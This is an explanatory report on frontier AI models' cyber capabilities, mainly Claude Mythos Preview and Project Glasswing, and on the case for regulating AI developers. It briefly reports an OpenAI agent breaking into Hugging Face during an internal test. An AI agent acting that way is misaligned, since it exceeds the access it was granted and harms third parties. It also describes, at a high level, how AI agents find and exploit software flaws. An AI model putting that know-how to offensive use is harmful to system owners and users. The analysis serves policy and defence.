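# Frontier AI capabilities in security-sensitive fields and the case for regulating AI development

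## The argument for regulating AI development and the terms it needs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models on huge amounts of text and computer code, then sell access to them for tasks ranging from drafting letters to writing software. Some of the models' abilities matter for security. The best models can now find and exploit flaws in widely used software and answer virology questions that used to require an expert. More specialised AI tools help scientists design viruses, molecules and materials. Governments have to decide whether frontier model developers need specific rules or whether the laws that apply to everyone are enough.

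Most of these abilities are dual use, which means that the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that finds vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone do what the software should prevent, helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the thief who wants to get in. The usual example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026 and declined to release to the public. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* describes the model as reducing the cost, effort and expertise needed for cyber work, for defenders and attackers alike.

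Capability, uplift and harm are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other available tools, such as internet search. If, hypothetically, 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 12 of 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is 2 percentage points, however well the model does in exams. Harm is what actually happens to people, and it requires more than uplift. A would-be bioterrorist with excellent advice still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn the hands-on skills that written instructions leave out.

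Little harm has been recorded so far. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The draft bill it discusses would let the government block a model over a foreseeable risk of roughly that size. But the absence of such disasters so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because they would be rare. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one.

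### Development, release and use

Rules on development govern training, internal testing and the security that protects a finished model from theft. Rules on release govern who gets access to the model, when, and after what checks. Rules on use govern what people do with it. Many of these are old laws, such as the law against breaking into computers, which applies whether or not the intruder had help from AI.

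Lawmakers' choice among these has practical consequences. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues for a power to pause a release, modeled on bank stress tests, while leaving companies free to train and test as they like. Such a power would not address an accident inside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of an unreleased model. Two days later two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore apparently not cover the breach that prompted it.

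The unregulated case is a baseline for comparison in which no special rules apply to AI developers. Criminal law still punishes attackers, victims can still sue, contracts still hold customers to terms of use, and companies still make voluntary promises. Hospitals, banks and power companies keep their own safety rules. The United States today is not unregulated in this sense. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November 2026, Tam found that federal safeguards were still largely voluntary, but that California already had a law on frontier developers in force and other states had passed theirs. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

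Voluntary restraint is part of that baseline, and Mythos is the best example of it. Anthropic held the model back even though, as Just Security stresses, no regulator could have made it do so. This could be a lucky escape or evidence that restraint works without a law, and one company's decision isn't enough to tell which.

### The five premises

The case for regulating AI developers took its present form in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would miss the danger. First, dangerous abilities can appear unpredicted during training, and users keep discovering new ones after release. Second, safeguards on a released model sometimes fail against people who try to get round them. Third, models spread through publication,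 theft or imitation to criminals and hostile governments beyond any regulator's reach. Rules on hospitals or power companies come too late to address these problems, so Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules that start during development, with safety standards, a duty to keep regulators informed, and enforcement, possibly including licences.

Put as a chain of steps, the argument needs five premises:

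1. Frontier models have the dangerous ability.
2. That ability adds more to attack than to defence.
3. Developers left alone bear too little of the harm.
4. A rule on developers would remove much of the risk.
5. That gain exceeds the rule's cost.

The argument needs all of these premises. If a model helps defenders more than attackers, keeping it from the public can leave everybody less safe. If developers already bear the harm they cause, they will take sensible precautions without being told to, and a rule only adds paperwork. Anderljung and colleagues did not claim to have established every premise. They wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities as severe as those they feared, so their case rested on a forecast. In a footnote, they granted that automated search for software flaws might eventually help defence more than attack. They also warned against overregulation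 and left the weighing of regulation's benefits against its drawbacks to later work.

Their best-known opponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that governments should mostly regulate its use. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (fraud by fake message). They argue that safeguards inside the model will therefore be too strict for honest users or useless against dishonest ones, and that the defences that matter are downstream, in email filters, patched software and checks on people who buy dangerous materials. Anderljung and colleagues had made nearly the same observation about context, but concluded that society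 has to act before a dangerous model becomes available. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should focus on resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from an attack, whoever launches it and whatever tool they use.

The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency duties for developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In May 2026, after Mythos, they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that government testing before release was a fairly mild step that could give defenders time. They oppose intervention that acts on anticipated harm, burdens toolmakers for what criminals do, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking, and they want a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has. Their main examples are licences and bans on publishing models.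 AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their starting point altogether, disputing, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that speculative risks deserve a low priority.

### The cost-benefit test

Whether a rule is worth its cost comes down to a comparison. Let r be the share of the risk that the rule removes, p the yearly probability of the disaster, H the harm if it happens, and C the yearly cost of the rule. C has to include what people lose when the rule delays a useful model or keeps it from them, as well as the developer's bills. The rule passes if

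r × p × H > C

The numbers in this example are invented. A model carries a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves that chance saves society an expected $50 million a year, two and a half times its $20 million annual cost.

Suppose the firm paying for the safeguard owns only $1 billion, so it can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce that by half, saving it $5 million. A firm that considers only its own finances will not spend $20 million to save $5 million. The other $9 billion of a disaster would fall on people outside the firm. Economists call such a cost a negative externality.

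Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed this limited-assets problem for accidents in general. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since they will never pay more. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such a company takes on dangerous work that it should have left alone, and it also spends too little on safety while doing the work.

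How badly this distorts a firm's choices depends on the liability rule. The $5 million figure assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that this gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from liability entirely. If courts treated the safeguard as proper care, buying it would save the firm its whole expected loss of $10 million, which is still only half the safeguard's price.

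The result also depends on how rich the firm is. With the same invented numbers, a firm with $4 billion to lose would buy the safeguard under strict liability, and one with $2 billion would buy it under negligence, if they expected victims to sue and win. The limited-assets argument is therefore weak for a very rich developer when the possible harm is moderate, but it gets stronger as the harm grows. If the loss and the safeguard's price were ten times larger, at $100 billion and $200 million, a firm under strict liability would need $40 billion at stake before it bought the safeguard voluntarily.

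Companies fear damage to their reputation as well as lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that carmakers' reputations suffer immediately when a product fails, while those of social media companies mostly have not suffered, because people can trace a crash to a car far more easily than a social ill to a recommendation algorithm. Both deterrents are weaker when nobody can trace a harm to a developer.

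Even where developers do bear too little of the harm, a safety rule is only one of the remedies. Shavell goes through several, and none is clean:

- Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the full expected loss through its premiums. It improves safety only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. If they can't, the insured firm may take less care than before.
- A minimum level of assets shuts out firms that could have paid for the expected loss though not for the worst case.
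- Criminal penalties reach people whom damages do not deter, but they are costly to impose.
- Direct safety rules work at once, within the limits of what the regulator knows. They leave the firm free to do too much of the dangerous activity as long as it follows the rules.

Regulators' limited knowledge is the weak point in regulating AI, since developers understand their own models better than officials do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) put this difference in knowledge first among four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. The others were firms that cannot pay, victims who never sue, and administrative cost. For frontier models, the knowledge gap favours liability, while the concerns that firms cannot pay and victims may not sue favour regulation. In a companion model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*,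 Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows p. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI catastrophes because there is neither a set of similar past events to count, as with car accidents, nor a precise model to calculate from, as in poker. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that there is no obvious way to measure the harm of restricting people's freedom on contested grounds.

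Published estimates do not solve this problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel also gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming practical safeguards. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 70% likely. The risks overlap, so the combined probability is lower, but it is hard to believe that many respondents had a total of that order in mind. The panel's answers about who is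 exposed are probably more reliable. They again describe an externality, because the panel held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks but thought users and the public most vulnerable to them.

The test is still useful for working out what would have to be true for a safeguard to be worth its cost. In the invented example, the yearly chance of disaster has to be above 0.4%. If the chance is 1%, the safeguard has to remove at least a fifth of the risk. People with different views of AI may never agree on whether the chance is above 0.4%, but the share of risk removed, r, is easier to investigate because it depends on things one can observe, such as whether attackers could get the same help from another model. If they nearly always could, r is close to zero and even a cheap rule fails the test. If the rule also takes a good tool away from defenders, r can be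 negative.

Each of the ten cases that follow tests a particular premise of the argument and has left enough public evidence to check it. Claude Mythos Preview and AI in chemistry and materials science test the dangerous ability itself. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos, and a laboratory trial with biology novices test what that ability adds to defence and to attack. The Hugging Face intrusion and the hacking campaign GTG-1002 test whether developers bear enough of the harm. The screening of DNA orders, open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) and American pre-release reviews test how much risk a rule on developers could remove. The state and European laws test what burdens such a rule imposes.

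## Claude Mythos Preview and what AI can find in software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no patch exists for it. If the claim is right, frontier models have dangerous abilities at least in software, which supports the first premise of the case for regulation. But Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, and only a small group of outsiders could try it.

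### How people and programs find flaws

Before language models, there were roughly two ways to look for vulnerabilities. An expert could read the code, which catches subtle mistakes but takes far too long for a program with hundreds of thousands of lines. The other way was to use automated tools. Static analysers scan code for patterns that are usually mistakes, while fuzzers feed a running program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzing is cheap to run, but it misses flaws that random input is unlikely to reach and flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets the wrong person log in.

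An AI agent works more like the expert reader, except that many copies can work at once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment sealed off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might go wrong and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that there was a flaw, with a demonstration of how to trigger it. In some cases it also wrote an exploit, working code that uses the flaw to attack a system. The researchers gave each copy a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw, and started with the files that the model had rated most promising. Another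 copy then reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

The demonstration is important because language models can report bugs that don't exist. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these automatically, so false reports are easy to rule out. The team had earlier sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bug reports from an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the bugs were real. Errors of logic, like the faulty login page, have no such automatic check, so somebody has to judge whether the program is doing something it shouldn't.

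### Anthropic's own results

Three of the flaws that Anthropic made public had been in open-source software for 16 to 27 years, even though anyone can read the code and many people had done so.

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Size of the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
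| FFmpeg, a library that many video services use | 16 years | Crash the program; a real break-in would be hard | Several hundred runs, roughly $10,000 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take complete control of some servers over the internet | Several hours, over hundreds of files |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs it would be. The $20,000 spent on all of them, which a criminal gang could afford, is therefore the better guide to what such a search costs, although it also paid for several dozen other findings.

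The FFmpeg flaw is a good example of what fuzzing misses. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010. Every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had overlooked it, even though researchers have written papers on how to fuzz this kind of software.

The FreeBSD flaw was much more serious. Mythos found it and wrote a working exploit without human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside security firm had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but with a person guiding it.

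Anthropic's other comparisons of Mythos with Opus 4.6 also show the biggest difference in writing exploits. Given flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so neither number counts attacks on a real browser.

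In a broader test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos caused 595 at the two mildest levels and a handful at the next two. It also reached the most severe level, complete control of the program, in ten cases, which Opus 4.6 never did.

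Mythos also did well with n-days, vulnerabilities that are already public but still endanger unpatched machines. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of them. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues say such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Zero-days are a cleaner test, because training data may have helped the model with n-days. In a few cases, it referred to published write-ups of the flaw.

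In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't use any of them to break in remotely because Linux has several layers of defence. Its only successful attacks on the kernel started from an ordinary user account on the same machine.

### What outsiders could check in April

The three flaws in the table are real. OpenBSD's and FFmpeg's developers have fixed theirs, and FreeBSD's has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. For most of the thousands of other flaws, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word, because more than 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which let anyone check later that it had those files in April, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the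 fingerprints prove nothing about what is in the files.

Anthropic also hired professional contractors to check 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The company extrapolated from this to more than a thousand critical flaws. But its procedure was to send the most severe bugs for human review, so the 198 are probably not a random sample, and agreement could well be lower among the rest.

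In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans was unclear. Anthropic's account partly answers the second complaint, though the company chose the examples. Carlini and colleagues say that the model found almost all the flaws on its own after the first prompt, but that their researchers worked with it to make some of the browser exploits more severe.

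### Firefox and the simulated networks

Mozilla provided the largest outside confirmation. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quoted its announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had identified. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The Mythos scan led to about twelve times as many, even though the easy flaws should already have been gone. Some of the difference may come from a bigger search rather than a better model.

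However, Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. This is a fair point against the idea that Mythos has superhuman insight, but it's less reassuring about risk, because elite researchers are scarce and most attackers can't hire one.

In most serious attacks, exploiting a flaw in one program is only the start. The intruder then has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and privileges. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether AI models can do this. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

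According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

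With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even a 30% success rate is dangerous for an undefended network. On a defended network, repeated failures would set off alarms. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for triggering alerts, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, and said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

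AISI also tracks how quickly these abilities are growing. It estimates how long various cyber tasks take human experts, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete this reliably was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

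Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It's hard to tell by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all of them every time. AISI also caps how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over the years, and this cap understates what newer models can do. But the human times for most tasks are expert guesses, and AISI didn't know whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

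### The curl scan

The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that has more than 20 billion installations. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access had run Mythos on curl's 176,000 lines of code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

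Curl is an unusually hard target, though. Stenberg's team had already checked it with several other AI tools, leading to two or three hundred bug fixes and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities in under a year. Stenberg points out that Mythos could find only the problems that remained. He still considers AI analysers significantly better than any older kind, partly because they notice when code doesn't do what its comments say or departs from a protocol's published standard. He thinks anyone with some time and curiosity can now find security problems.

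So his criticism is of Anthropic's claim to be special, and if anything it strengthens the first premise. If Mythos added little because other models were already good at finding flaws, then the ability was widely available before Anthropic decided to hold anything back. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute that wants urgent government action, likewise dates a notable jump in AI cyber skills to the release of Opus 4.6 in February.

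Later events at curl don't fully support either side. In late August Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were both no longer finding anything to report. Within days a rival tool found six more vulnerabilities, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, an account from the company that sells the tool. Code can evidently still contain vulnerabilities when the best-known model finds none.

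Then in September an Anthropic researcher, using the company's new OSS Scanner service, reported what Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. In principle it let a malicious server run code on a victim's machine, but he thought a successful attack was unlikely and most attempts would only cause a crash. In November the same service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team had accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as real but ordinary bugs. He doesn't think Anthropic has said which model the service uses.

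Curl's 11% acceptance rate is far below the 89% agreement that Anthropic's contractors reported. The two aren't directly comparable, since curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and the contractors were grading severe flaws in other software. But the low rate does suggest that AI tools are better at finding mistakes in code than at judging which ones are dangerous, which is a reason to discount any headline count that the software's own developers haven't checked. Even so, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, compared with the 188 that the project had published in its entire history up to May.

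### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, which resolves much of the disagreement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. It found that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

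Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, help explain the gap between the two models. In both, a model receives a description of a real vulnerability and must build an exploit for it, so neither measures the ability to find vulnerabilities.

- ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. It leaves the usual protections on and awards points for each of 16 capabilities that the exploit gains. Running code of the attacker's choice earns all 16.
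- ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. It turns the usual protections off and counts only exploits that run the attacker's code. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is possible for just 60–70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos's lead to large jumps on these two tests, on AISI's ranges, and on an Anthropic benchmark for attacks on cryptocurrency programs. On several older benchmarks, Mythos and GPT-5.5 both scored so close to the maximum that the gap between them was hard to see. Some early comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos.

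Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for vulnerability discovery. It did find that the number of serious vulnerabilities published from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free usage for finding vulnerabilities, so people were also searching much harder. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. The curl scan fits the claim about earlier models well, but the Firefox result is harder to reconcile with it unless Mozilla's second search was several times larger than its first.

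Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI judged it modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out an operation from start to finish, Anthropic reported scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, another of its recent models.

The first premise holds for software, with two reservations. First, none of these tests pitted the AI against a competent security team, so the evidence covers flaws in programs and badly defended networks, of which there are plenty. Second, it is unclear who can use the ability. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. If ordinary criminals could do the same, the number of capable attackers would grow enormously. But engineers at an AI company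 are not typical beginners, and an anecdote without a comparison group can't show how much difference Mythos made.

Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos specifically for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer therefore can't easily leave them out of a model that is good at programming. According to Carlini and colleagues, the same improvements made Mythos better at both exploiting and patching flaws. Anderljung and colleagues had warned of such unplanned abilities in 2023. AISI's trend shows that progress in this direction was foreseeable, though the size of the jump apparently was not.

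## Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

The second premise of the case for regulation is that an ability like Mythos's helps attackers more than defenders. Project Glasswing is the best test of this so far. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos. It gave the model to organisations that build or run important software so that they could fix its flaws before criminals had a comparable tool.

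### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Finding a flaw protects users only once they are running a repaired version of the program. Anthropic (2026) describes the early steps in this process on a public dashboard that tracks its scans of open-source software. The model produces candidates, or suspected flaws. Staff at six outside security firms then try to trigger them and rate the severity of those that prove real. Rating takes judgement, because a serious-looking mistake may be in code that attackers can't normally reach.

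The next step is coordinated disclosure. Whoever found the flaw tells the program's maintainers in private and gives them time to fix it, traditionally 90 days, before telling everyone else. The maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers, have to understand the report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), severe bugs found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-generated ones.

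Most users are still exposed at this point. A lot of open-source code is built into companies' products, and those companies have to add the fix to their software before customers can install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, drew attention to this delay in 2025, as The Record reported. Customers then have to test and install the update, often on machines they can't easily switch off.

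### Restricted access for defenders

Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. By May the project had about 50 partners. They worked under confidentiality agreements that they had originally requested. Anthropic loosened the agreements that month so that partners could share findings with other companies, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

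In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its larger Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as investigating break-ins. The middle tier adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. The highest is for a small group of organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar systems. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together. Existing Glasswing members went straight into the highest tier.

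Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how the tiers affected Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, when Anthropic ran it 50 times on CyScenarioBench, the test of complete cyber operations. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. On the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. On the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34. The restrictions therefore make a big difference when someone simply asks for help with an attack, but the figures don't show how well they would work against someone trying to bypass them.

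Partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either figure, because companies often fix their own products without publishing anything, but the open-source scans are much easier to track.

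### The May figures

By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all candidates |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |
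| High or critical bugs reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The 530 reports include 175 bugs that Anthropic sent without a human check, at the maintainers' request, so the reports are not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. The severity ratings for those 175 bugs came from the model.

The first big drop is at human assessment, because more than two thirds of the candidates that the model considered severe had not yet been examined by a person. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates to turn out to be high or critical, assuming that the unexamined ones are confirmed at the same rate as the rest. The second big drop is at repair. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90-day window had barely begun, maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it, and the people who do this work were overloaded.

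Open-source projects seem to have more trouble with this than companies do. Anthropic also sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That number includes vulnerabilities of any severity, so it isn't directly comparable with 75. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a company fixing its own code doesn't need to persuade a volunteer to read a report.

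### The dispute over the count

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed Glasswing more closely than any other outsider. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Garrity works from Anthropic's published records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September. Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding it has reported or plans to report, listed only 202 of them as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421 fixed. Garrity also noticed that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

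His most useful comparison is of severity ratings. Among the findings that both sides had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Claude gave those ratings to only 27% of its candidates in May, but Anthropic reports the worst ones first, which raises the share among reported findings. That doesn't explain the gap between Claude and the maintainers, because both rated the same flaws. The true gap may be larger, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, and a maintainer who thinks a report isn't a vulnerability has no reason to publish one.

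In November, Garrity followed up with VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The total had grown to 37,966, but the ledger listed only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. He called the numbers damning.

This is too harsh. *Glasswing* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site that runs its own AI bug-hunting service, compared Garrity's numbers with the dashboard. By then the dashboard counted 629 patched flaws, including fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. On this measure, patches had risen by 208 since September. Garrity also took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same bugs first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are a sign of sloppy bookkeeping,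 but they aren't evidence that others found the bugs first.

Even by the better count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects by November. In May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some of the unpatched findings need no patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check.

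Anthropic has a backlog too. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, yet only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that nobody would bother to fix, but Anthropic says many are waiting because there aren't enough people to process them. The 94.2% "true positive" rate on its dashboard covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, a sixth of the total.

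Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, the service behind the batch of 45 reports to curl. It lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. They learn of flaws sooner, but they now have to do the sorting that Anthropic had been paying security firms to do.

### Whether attackers have gained

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. New CVEs rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's summary, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

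Attackers exploit only a tiny share of the growing total of vulnerabilities, but the number they exploit is rising too. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, then attacks on n-days, the flaws that are already public, rose from about 3 a month to 6 or 7. Google's analysts also attribute most of the growth to n-days and think attackers may be using AI to turn published patches into working attacks.

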